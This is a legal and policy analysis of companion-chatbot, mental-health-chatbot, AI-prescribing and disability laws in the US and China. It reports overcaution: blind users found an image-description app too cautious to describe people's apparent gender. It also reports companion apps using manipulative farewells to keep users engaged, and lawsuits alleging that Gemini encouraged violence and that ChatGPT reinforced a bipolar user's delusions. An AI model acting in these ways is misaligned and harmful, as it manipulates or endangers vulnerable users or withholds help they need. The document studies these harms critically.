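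Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in six states that closely resemble Oregon's law but add exceptions that shield AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Google intervened on at least three of them. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which campaigned for an alternative bill in Hawaii, fears that legislators will think they have solved the problem while children remain unprotected.

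If a law on companion chatbots exempts tools designed primarily for research or productivity, a provider can try to claim the exemption for its general-purpose assistant, even if some users treat the assistant as a partner. The law still covers the assistant if the exemption is limited to tools that cannot discuss anything else.

Google has a direct interest in whether these laws cover general-purpose assistants. NPR describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini. The family alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are imperfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered a case like his.

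There is still a fair argument for treating assistants differently. In the study of simulated teenage emergencies that JCOTS cites, general-purpose assistants did much better than companions. A rule against remembering personal details is also a bigger drawback in a tool that people use for work and study. These are reasons to adjust particular duties, but they don't justify exempting assistants from crisis protocols.

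The industry did not oppose every rule. In April 2026, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119 an important step in the right direction but opposed it without amendments (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The state Senate passed the bill 39–0, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

SB 243 passed more easily partly because its authors weakened it. An earlier draft would have stopped providers from using a companion chatbot to increase engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). The enacted law has no such rule, and Governing reports that the bill lost supporters as its authors narrowed it.

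### Manipulative farewells

That missing rule matters because manipulation at the end of a chat appears to work. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave to goodbyes. More than a third used a manipulative tactic. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described the character physically holding the user back. One app, Flourish, used no such tactics, which suggests that a companion can do without them.

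The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with about 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral reply. Curiosity and anger kept people talking, but enjoyment did not, so a company that measured only time spent could mistake anger for satisfaction.

The experiments used short conversations, so they don't show whether manipulative goodbyes make anyone lonelier or more dependent over several months. The participants were also adults, while the new laws mainly protect minors.

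A provider could comply fully with Article 47 and SB 243 even if its companion chatbot told every user who tried to leave, "Please don't leave me, I'll be so sad." S9051B would prohibit this statement to minors and unverified users as an emotional appeal. Adam's Law would require reasonable measures against it because the chatbot claims an emotion and discourages the child from taking a break.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

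Companion laws commonly require providers to remind users that a chatbot is not human, but legislators have much less evidence for this duty. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that frequent reminders could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Some users confide in a companion because it is software and will not judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to reveal more.

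A reminder could also hurt a distressed user. If a man has just told his companion chatbot that nobody else cares about him, he may take a notice that it is not a person as confirmation that he is alone.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued from related research and did not test New York's or California's notices. Their concern is strongest for reminders on a fixed timer, which can appear whatever the user is discussing, including during a crisis. A reminder at the start of a conversation carries less risk. Providers could test different timings and wordings on consenting adults, but neither first-generation law requires them to find out whether their notices help.

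Compliance will be hard to judge for similar reasons. SB 243 does not require an audit, and its annual counts of crisis referrals will be difficult to interpret. A high count could mean that a provider detects danger well, that many of its users are in danger, or that its filter flags harmless song lyrics. The audits under Adam's Law should reveal more, although the attorney general's copies will be confidential. Starting in 2028, the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits, according to GovBuddy.

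### Federal proposals and preemption

Congress has considered going further than either state. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require providers to verify every user's age. The original bill also proposed fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct by minors. It has not become law. A total ban would be clearer than New York's list of features, but it would deny teenagers even a companion that had passed careful testing. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* describes a milder bipartisan bill, the CHATBOT Act, which focuses on parental oversight.

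Federal law could also weaken state protections through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Baker Botts' *AI chatbot regulation*). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court. The order also asked officials to draft a preemption bill, but excluded child-safety laws from it.

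A free-speech challenge seems a more immediate danger to S9051B. The law restricts what fictional characters may express to players of unknown age, so a provider could rely on *Brown*, the violent-games case. New York could defend the rules on suicide and sexual material more easily than the rule on personal opinions. If a court struck down one part, a severability clause would keep the rest in force.

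### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates companions for adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. Under the draft, a provider had to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a person take over when someone threatened suicide. Services with at least a million registered users needed a security assessment. The rule on leaving addresses the farewells De Freitas studied, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent for adults. Alongside these protections for users, the draft required companies to follow the state's restrictions on political content.

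### What companion laws require

The table includes Adam's Law along with the other three laws. The two newer laws apply mainly to minors, though S9051B also protects users whose age the provider has not checked.

| Duty | Article 47 | SB 243 | Adam's Law | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Partly. Notices only. | Partly. Notices only. | Mostly. Covers claims to be human and most attempts to diagnose or treat. | Mostly. Covers claims to be human or a professional. |
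| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | No | No | Yes, through reasonable measures | Yes |
| 3. Testing before release | No | No | Yes, by the provider, with outside audits | No |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | No | Partly. Counts crisis referrals. | Partly. Outsiders can report incidents to the provider. | No. The public can complain to the state. |
| 5. Change control | No | No | Yes, for substantial modifications | No |
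| 6. Crisis response | Yes | Yes | Yes, with alerts to parents in some cases | Partly. Prohibits encouragement but requires no referral. |
| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 8. Continuity and access | No | No | No | No |

### Protection that ends at 18

The new duties leave a large gap in protection for adults. Once a New York provider has confirmed that a user is at least 18, S9051B no longer prohibits its companion chatbot from flattering the user, claiming to love them or begging them to stay. Legislators had a reason to limit these restrictions to minors, since adults may choose a romance with a fictional character.

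That argument supports letting a companion act as a lover, but not releasing one without testing. In California, a provider can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children, and then it doesn't have to assess the risks to adults. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. If more companies do the same, the law will keep children away from untested companions, but adults, including lonely 19-year-olds, will still be able to use them.

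California could extend the risk assessments and audits in its children's rules to adult users without extending the rest of those rules. A provider would then have to find out whether its companion chatbot encourages suicide or worsens delusions, but it could still offer adults a chatbot that plays a jealous vampire.

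## Mental-health chatbots regulated like health professionals in Utah and Illinois

Utah and Illinois protect people of any age, but only when a chatbot does work close to a therapist's, whereas California's and New York's newest companion laws mainly protect minors. Utah lets companies offer these therapist-like chatbots under certain conditions. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, though they may use AI to assist them.

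### Two laws for one product

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), HB 452, took effect in May 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), HB 1806, took effect that August.

| | Utah, HB 452 | Illinois, HB 1806 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Generative AI that converses much as a licensed therapist would, if its provider claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition | Any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, with or without AI |
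| Exemptions | Tools that only give scripted output, such as guided meditations, or only match people with human therapists | Religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy |
| Main duties | Disclose the AI, protect users' data and limit advertising | Have a licensed professional conduct the therapy |
| Enforcement | Division of Consumer Protection | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
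| Penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation and $5,000 for breaching an order, plus injunctions and repayment | Up to $10,000 per violation, after a hearing |
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 |

In Utah, a mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before the first use, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks. The provider may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share health information only in limited cases, such as with a doctor when the user consents. The provider must also label advertisements and may not use what users write to decide which products to show them.

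The advertising rules leave one gap by letting a provider use a user's messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The law therefore appears to let the provider offer a subscription just after someone says they feel hopeless, though the provider could not reword the offer to suit that person's mood.

Illinois legislators treated therapy chatbots like unqualified practitioners. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez compared a therapy chatbot to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. Chatbot providers can't use the exemption for peer support, because the Illinois General Assembly limited it to people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

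Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes if they take full responsibility for the results. If they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. AI may draft a treatment plan for the therapist to review, but it may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client or "detect emotions or mental states".

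These last two limits could stop some careful uses of AI. Read literally, the second would prevent a therapist from using software that searches a client's diary for signs of suicidal thinking, even if the therapist checked every alert. The first would prevent a clinic from offering a closely supervised chatbot, as researchers did in the Therabot trial. The Act makes no exception for chatbots authorised by the FDA, so a court might have to decide whether federal law overrides the ban.

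### Utah's optional safety policy

HB 452's most demanding provisions are optional. A provider that follows them gains a defence if the state accuses it of breaking Utah's rules on unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct.

To use the defence, the provider must document its models and training data, file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The provider must have procedures for responding to acute danger in real time, and for putting users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". It must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.

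Comparing the harm from chatbots with the harm from human therapists is sensible but difficult, because nobody routinely counts the harm that therapists cause. Utah also leaves much of the checking to the provider. Before the law passed, two state officials, Busse and Boyd, proposed a safe harbour for developers and listed third-party audits among its possible requirements. The enacted version accepts internal audits.

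The defence does not block an injured user's negligence claim, so it is less worrying than a rule that grants companies immunity in exchange for safety paperwork. But a company that doesn't expect the state to accuse it of unlicensed practice has little reason to file a policy.

### What a human therapist owes a client

Ordinary consumer law lets a company pursue its own interests if it doesn't mislead or injure its customers. A therapist owes a client more, because the client is often vulnerable, reveals things that could be used against them, and cannot easily judge whether the treatment is good.

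| Duty | What a therapist must do | Equivalent for a chatbot | Who could bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Complete training and supervised practice, and usually pass an exam | Approval of a particular version for a particular purpose | The provider |
| Competence | Stay within their training and refer other cases | Tests, limits on its role and transfer to a person | The provider, with information from the model's developer |
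| Confidentiality | Keep what clients say private, with some exceptions | Limits on storing, sharing and using chats | The provider and its contractors |
| Loyalty | Put the client's interests ahead of their own | No design or sales target that works against the user | The provider |
| Duty to warn | In many states, act on a client's serious threat against someone | Detection of threats, followed by human review | Trained staff at the provider |
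| Discipline | Answer to a board that can suspend their licence | A regulator's power to suspend a version | The provider and any supervising clinician |

Confidentiality is the easiest of these to transfer to chatbots, and HB 452 already covers much of it. But HB 452 does not give chats with software the privilege that therapy has under *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in therapy. What a user tells a chatbot could therefore become evidence in a divorce.

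Loyalty matters most for alignment. A good therapist ends treatment when the client no longer benefits, even though this means losing a paying client. A chatbot cannot feel this conflict of interest, but its provider can build it in by training the model on replies that keep people subscribed. The duty therefore has to fall on the provider. A regulator could check compliance by examining what the provider rewards in training, which measures it uses to choose between versions of the chatbot, and what it pays its managers to achieve.

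The duty to warn is much harder to transfer. It comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the person whom a patient threatens.

A therapist makes this judgement about a few dozen clients whom they know. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100 pose a threat. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider reported them all to the police, it would expose thousands of people who had written a violent story or vented about a boss. Trained staff who don't know the users would have to read the flagged chats first.

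Suspending a therapist interrupts care for that therapist's clients, but suspending a chatbot may cut off every user on the same day. A company can also treat a fine as a business expense, whereas losing a licence ends a therapist's career. Requiring a named clinician to be responsible for the chatbot would restore some of that personal risk, though it would be unfair to a clinician who cannot change the product.

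### Laws against implying a licence

Some legislators have taken the narrower approach of regulating what a chatbot appears to be. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from functioning as licensed health professionals and restricts marketing that suggests clinical expertise.

A rule against false credentials would help someone who believes that a character called "Dr Sarah, psychologist" has a degree. An honest provider would have to do almost nothing to comply. But a provider can remove the title and leave the advice unchanged, so the rule mostly prevents false claims of competence and does little to improve the advice.

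### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Utah has also tried to give an AI system professional authority gradually. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments. The app analyses photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

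The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

Doctors approve the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them. Up to the 500th, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. Doctors then check only a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes conditions that apply to pilots of this kind:

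- Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage.
- To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have referred.
- In the last stage, doctors must audit at least 10% of cases each month.
- The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then resume checking every prescription.

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and Nolla must self-insure or buy malpractice cover. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prevents Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Utah has therefore relaxed its licensing rules without removing the patient's right to sue.

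Doctors have disagreed with the state about how much supervision is enough. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state has in effect given an AI a medical licence. He and other experts want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, similar to the "competency" approach the FDA has suggested.

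Utah's AI office has since tightened Doctronic's agreement. Originally, the AI could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The National Law Review counted 192 drugs on the AI's list, so some might hardly have been prescribed by then. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions separately.

### Whether therapy could work in stages

The same problem would be worse for a therapy chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 50 involves suicidal thoughts, so a review of 500 conversations includes about ten that do. A chatbot that mishandles a quarter of these would have roughly a 6% chance of handling all ten correctly. Its provider should have to pass a separate test for each serious kind of conversation, using simulated patients where real cases are rare.

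Reviewers would also find therapy harder to judge than acne treatment. Dermatologists can look at the same photograph and choose from the same few creams, but competent therapists may disagree about whether to comfort a grieving client or stay silent, and the harm from a bad reply may appear weeks later.

Utah already has a pilot closer to mental health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions and must immediately refer the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality or mania. But renewing a prescription is a narrow decision with a clear stopping point, while a therapy chatbot makes a small clinical decision in every reply.

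Utah may soon replace temporary agreements with permanent rules. A draft law published on 24 November 2026 distinguishes AI that assists a clinician, AI that acts under a written protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and AI that works without meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a health provider and still allow malpractice claims. Placing the duty on the company seems right, because it can change the system, while a doctor who checks a tenth of the cases cannot prevent most mistakes.

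### An assistant that never calls itself a therapist

Suppose a man panics whenever he drives over a bridge. A therapy app and a general-purpose assistant use the same model, and both give him the same plan for facing the fear in small steps.

The app clearly falls under HB 452. The assistant might too, because the law covers a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can help someone manage a mental-health condition, and many people reasonably believe that about ChatGPT. But a court might hesitate to read the law so broadly. The definition applies to the whole technology, not to individual conversations, so if it covered the assistant, the provider could not use even a Utah user's request for a recipe to choose advertisements.

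Another Utah law, SB 226, partly fills the gap. It requires disclosure in "high risk" interactions, including those in which a chatbot offers mental-health care, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). This disclosure would add little for the man, because he almost certainly knows already that he is talking to an AI.

In Illinois, a company could not lawfully offer the app as therapy. The assistant's provider could argue that it offers general information or self-help and never purports to offer therapy. The state could reply that a plan for overcoming panic is a service to improve mental health. If the provider won, the man could practise with an unsupervised chatbot at home, even though a therapist could not give him a supervised one to use for the same purpose between sessions.

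Licensing laws for humans have a similar gap, since a friend may give advice that a stranger could not sell as therapy. But a company that gives such advice to millions of people, keeps the transcripts and charges for the service is not much like a friend. Legislators could attach a few duties to the conversation itself, so that once a user seeks help with a mental-health problem, any provider would have to keep the exchange out of advertising, avoid pressing the user to stay, and respond properly to a crisis. Software would have to recognise such conversations and would sometimes get it wrong, but mistakenly banning advertisements would not harm anyone's health.

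### What the two laws require

The table separates Utah's compulsory rules from its optional policy. The Illinois column covers therapists who use AI as the law allows.

| Duty | Utah, compulsory | Utah, with a filed policy | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Partly. Disclosure of the AI. | Yes. Users must also understand its limits. | Partly. Clients must consent to AI when a therapist records or transcribes sessions. |
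| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | Partly. Advertising limits only. | Mostly. Safety must come before engagement and profit. | Mostly, through the therapist's own duties. |
| 3. Testing before release | No | Yes, by the provider | No |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | No | Partly. Regular reviews, but no incident reports to the state. | No |
| 5. Change control | No | Partly. Regular tests, but not before each update. | No |
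| 6. Crisis response | No | Yes | Mostly. The therapist must respond. |
| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Courts can order repayment to consumers. | Partly, for the same reason | Partly. The therapist is responsible, and the state can impose fines. |
| 8. Continuity and access | No | No | No. The ban can itself remove a service. |

### Losing access to help

The main objection to Illinois's approach is that some people will get no help at all. A licensed therapist is usually better than a chatbot at judging danger, but that doesn't help someone who faces a six-month wait or cannot pay. The FDA's advisers saw potential benefits from chatbots for people in this position.

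There is some evidence that people could lose something useful when a state bans mental-health chatbots. In one trial, people who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list, which is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise have to wait. However, staff supervised Therabot throughout, so the trial is weaker evidence of what people lose when a state bans an unsupervised app.

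The ban probably also removes less help than its critics fear, because most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose chatbots. An Illinois resident who loses a therapy app can still open ChatGPT. That weakens the case for the ban, however, since the resident may switch from a product that therapists helped design to one designed without them.

Illinois could keep its ban on unsupervised AI therapists and still let licensed therapists offer a tested chatbot between sessions. The therapist would know the client's history, and the provider would have to alert someone when a conversation went wrong. This change wouldn't help people without a therapist. Utah's approach is better for them, if Utah makes the testing and crisis procedures in its optional policy compulsory.

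## Chatbots as assistive technology under disability and accessibility law

Illinois's ban on AI therapy can take away a tool that some people find useful, and disability law treats that kind of loss as a harm in itself. Disability law raises two questions about a chatbot: whether disabled people must be able to use it, and whether it counts as assistive technology, like a wheelchair or a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud). Most of the resulting duties fall on schools, employers and public bodies, and few fall on chatbot providers.

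### Making a chatbot usable

Accessibility laws mostly rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international technical standard, and usually require its middle level, AA. Under version 2.1, a person must be able to send a chatbot a message without a mouse, and a screen reader must be able to announce that a reply has arrived.

The guidelines cover how a reply reaches the user but don't require the reply to be accurate. Level AA doesn't require plain language either, so a chatbot that writes long, dense paragraphs can pass even if a stroke survivor with aphasia cannot follow its answers.

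| Law | Who must comply | Technical standard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), Title II | State and local governments, including public schools | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller bodies and special districts |
| ADA, Title III | Private businesses open to the public | None for websites or apps | Already in force |
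| Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act | Federal agencies | WCAG 2.0 AA | Already in force |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that offer listed products and services to consumers | Functional requirements, usually met through a European standard based on WCAG | 28 June 2025, with some transitional periods until 2030 |

The Title II rule covers web content and apps that a public body offers through a contract or licence. A city that rents a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits is therefore responsible for the chatbot's accessibility. The city can use the contract to demand improvements from the provider, but the rule does not bind the provider directly.

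Larger public bodies originally had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave public bodies of all sizes another year. The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible material at scale. It also noted that public bodies were using generative AI to produce new material that might be inaccessible, such as pictures without text descriptions.

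The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule followed 14 years of consideration and was already a compromise. The department acknowledged that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them. The ADA's general ban on discrimination still applies in the meantime.

Title III matters more to companies such as OpenAI and Replika, but courts disagree about whether it covers businesses without physical premises. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts let deaf viewers proceed with a claim against Netflix over missing captions. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the ADA did not apply to Netflix because its service had no connection to a physical place. ChatGPT also lacks such a connection. A user who won under Title III could obtain a court order and legal fees, but not damages.

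The Justice Department has never set a web standard for private businesses. It abandoned an attempt to do so in 2017. The 2026 delay applies only to public bodies, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) suggests that it could affect a future rule for businesses.

Section 508 generally requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, so a provider that wants their business has to show how well its chatbot meets the accessibility standard. Other customers may benefit too, because a provider has little reason to maintain a less accessible version for them.

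The European Accessibility Act binds companies directly, but only for listed products and services, such as smartphones, consumer banking, e-books and online sales. Chatbots are not on the list, but the Act covers websites and apps through which consumers make contracts, so it applies to a shop's sales bot and probably to the pages where people subscribe to a companion chatbot. It is less clear whether the Act covers the conversations that follow. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet are exempt.

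### When a chatbot is assistive technology

In US federal law, the Assistive Technology Act defines an assistive technology device as any item, piece of equipment or product system used to increase, maintain or improve the functional capabilities of a person with a disability. It can be an ordinary commercial product, a modified one or one made for a particular person. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) has a nearly identical definition for children.

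The definition depends on use and function, so the same chatbot can be assistive technology for one person and not for another. A man with a brain injury who asks ChatGPT to turn a hospital letter into a checklist is using it as assistive technology, but his sister isn't if she asks for the same checklist to save time. OpenAI's intentions for what ChatGPT should do don't matter under this definition, although the FDA would consider them.

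A product can meet the definition of assistive technology without any proof that it is safe or effective. Meeting the definition does not by itself impose duties on the maker. The Assistive Technology Act mainly funds state programmes that lend and demonstrate devices. Other laws give people a claim to the technology, usually against an institution. Under the ADA, for example, an employer with at least 15 staff may have to exempt a dyslexic employee from an office ban on chatbots, unless this would cause undue hardship.

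The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, also places its duties on governments. They must promote the development, availability and use of assistive technologies, giving priority to affordable ones, and provide accessible information about them. The EU and all its member states have joined the convention. The United States has signed it but has not ratified it.

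### Be My AI, an image describer for blind people

The app Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which originally used OpenAI's GPT-4. The user photographs something, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions, such as which tin contains soup. If the answer is unclear, the user can still call a volunteer.

Users value the detail. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of visually impaired people who use such tools, one participant enjoyed learning from a photograph that a friend was East Asian, which a sighted person would probably have noticed on meeting the friend. But eight participants had trouble with how Be My AI described people's identities, particularly gender and age.

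Some of these problems were minor. The app overestimated the age of one participant's daughter by a year, as a sighted stranger might. Another complaint was that the app was too cautious when it called someone "a person" without saying whether they looked like a man or a woman. A provider may reasonably not want its model to guess people's identities, but blind users then miss information that sighted people get by looking. As a good compromise, one participant suggested that the app say "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman" and let the user judge her age.

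Mistakes about household products can be more dangerous. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects AI descriptions of products, explains that blind people can find it hard to identify errors. A confidence rating or several possible descriptions could help, but most apps offer little of this kind. Blurred or badly framed photographs add to the problem, and a blind user may not know that a photograph is poor.

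Suppose a woman who uses a screen reader photographs a medicine bottle with her thumb over part of the label. The app reads "25 mg" as "5 mg", and her screen reader clearly announces the wrong dose. The app could meet every WCAG requirement and still give her dangerous information.

Experience doesn't fully protect users from recognition errors. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), an exploratory study, found that participants had difficulty judging how often a recognition system was wrong and which answers were wrong. Earlier research found that blind people tend to trust such systems too much. The study's participants liked to compare results from several apps. This is sensible, but it helps less if the apps use the same model and repeat its mistake, whereas a volunteer is a more independent check.

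Accessibility law does not require the provider to test this product on photographs taken by blind people, or to make it prompt the user for another photograph when a label is unreadable, although a duty suited to the product would require both.

### School bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers preschool through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, and the city allows limited use in high schools. It bans companion chatbots in every grade, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials are disabling AI features in 38 programs that schools already use.

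The Los Angeles school district went further, using software to block all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). The ban covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies, according to Merod's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

New York City Public Schools states that its AI policy does not apply to assistive technology provided through an Individualized Education Program (IEP) or a 504 plan. An IEP sets out a child's special education, while a 504 plan usually lists accommodations for a disabled child who doesn't need special education. Route Fifty's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives the example of eye-tracking technology for students with cerebral palsy.

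It is unclear whether Los Angeles has a similar written exemption, but a local ban cannot override federal law. Under the IDEA, a team that includes the child's parents and teachers must consider whether the child needs assistive technology. If the child needs it to receive an appropriate education, the district must provide it for free. Parents who disagree with the decision can ask for a hearing. The IDEA places these duties on the district rather than the chatbot's provider.

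A 12-year-old with dyslexia might use a chatbot to simplify her history reading. In New York City, she can keep using it if her individualized education program (IEP) provides for it. If she found the chatbot herself, she may lose access on the first day of term and have to wait for a meeting. The city also promises disabled students continued access to "other necessary tools", which might cover her in the meantime.

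Technical limits could still make it hard to exempt one child from a ban. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes such bans as very difficult to carry out because so many digital tools now contain generative AI. A district that disables a feature for a whole school must also be able to restore it for that child.

The exemption gives disabled students access to the tool, but also exposes them to the faults that led the city to restrict it. New York City Public Schools warns that generative AI can produce inaccurate or biased information and make it easier for students to avoid thinking. The girl's IEP team has to decide whether she needs the chatbot, but nobody has to test whether its simplified history is accurate or whether it praises her essays regardless of their quality.

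### A disability argument without a disability claim

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in July 2026 over his attempted suicide the year before. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* calls his complaint the first against OpenAI to detail the specific risks to disabled people. Lines alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus even though he had told it his diagnosis. When he worried that he was deluded, it allegedly told him doubt was part of the journey.

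The complaint against OpenAI published by Tech Justice Law makes seven legal claims, none of which relies on a disability-rights statute. They include product liability, ordinary negligence, unfair competition and an alleged breach of California's rules against practising medicine without a licence.

The complaint nonetheless alleges that OpenAI denied Lines "full and equal advantages, privileges, and services" because of his disability. The wording closely resembles that of California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to business establishments of every kind and provides at least $4,000 in damages for each violation.

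An Unruh claim would probably have been difficult because the plaintiff must generally prove intentional discrimination unless the business also violated the ADA. An ADA claim would have faced the same obstacle as the one against Netflix in California. OpenAI gave Lines the same model as everyone else, and even if that model was more dangerous for people with bipolar disorder, that would not by itself prove intent.

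Lines could argue that OpenAI knew about the danger, citing the company's October 2025 disclosure that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, fewer than the 800,000 given in the complaint. But the disclosure came after Lines's suicide attempt, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand.

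It is also hard to say what equal treatment would require. Lines argues that ChatGPT should have flagged someone with a known history of bipolar disorder who made grandiose claims for weeks. That seems reasonable when the warning signs are present, but if the diagnosis alone triggered restrictions, a woman who mentioned her bipolar disorder while asking about a recipe might get worse help than other people.

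A better accommodation would let users choose safeguards while they are well. Someone could tell the chatbot to question any talk of a divine mission, end conversations after midnight or suggest calling a particular friend. Some protections could also apply to everyone, without singling out users with bipolar disorder. According to the complaint, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a divine being when Lines asked it to speak as God in October 2025, after OpenAI had updated it.

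### What disability and accessibility law requires

The table separates the chatbot's provider from the institutions that use the chatbot or decide who may use it.

| Duty | The provider | Schools, employers and public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | No | No. They must provide access, not check whether answers are true. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | No | No |
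| 3. Testing before release | Partly. Services covered by the EU Act must meet accessibility requirements. | Partly, for accessibility only. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | Partly. Services covered by the EU Act must report accessibility failures. | Partly. Schools must review each IEP at least once a year. |
| 5. Change control | Partly. Updates must keep a service covered by the EU Act accessible. | No |
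| 6. Crisis response | No | No |
| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Coverage is uncertain in the United States. | Partly. People can seek accommodations and court orders. |
| 8. Continuity and access | Partly. Some providers owe access, but not continuity. | Mostly. They must accommodate disabled people unless they have a legally valid reason not to. |

### Judging a chatbot by what its user can do

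The focus on functional capabilities helps distinguish healthy reliance from harmful dependence. A blind man who opens Be My AI forty times a day may be cooking and travelling more independently than before. A socially anxious woman who rehearses phone calls with a companion chatbot gains something if she then makes the calls, but loses something if she stops phoning anyone, however much she enjoys talking to the chatbot. She could spend the same amount of time with it in either case, so measuring that time would not distinguish the two.

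No disability law requires a provider to measure whether its chatbot expands what users can do, though a school's annual review of a child's individualized education program (IEP) comes close. The IEP team reviews the child's progress and can replace a tool that isn't helping. A provider could similarly ask consenting users after six months what they can do that they could not do before.

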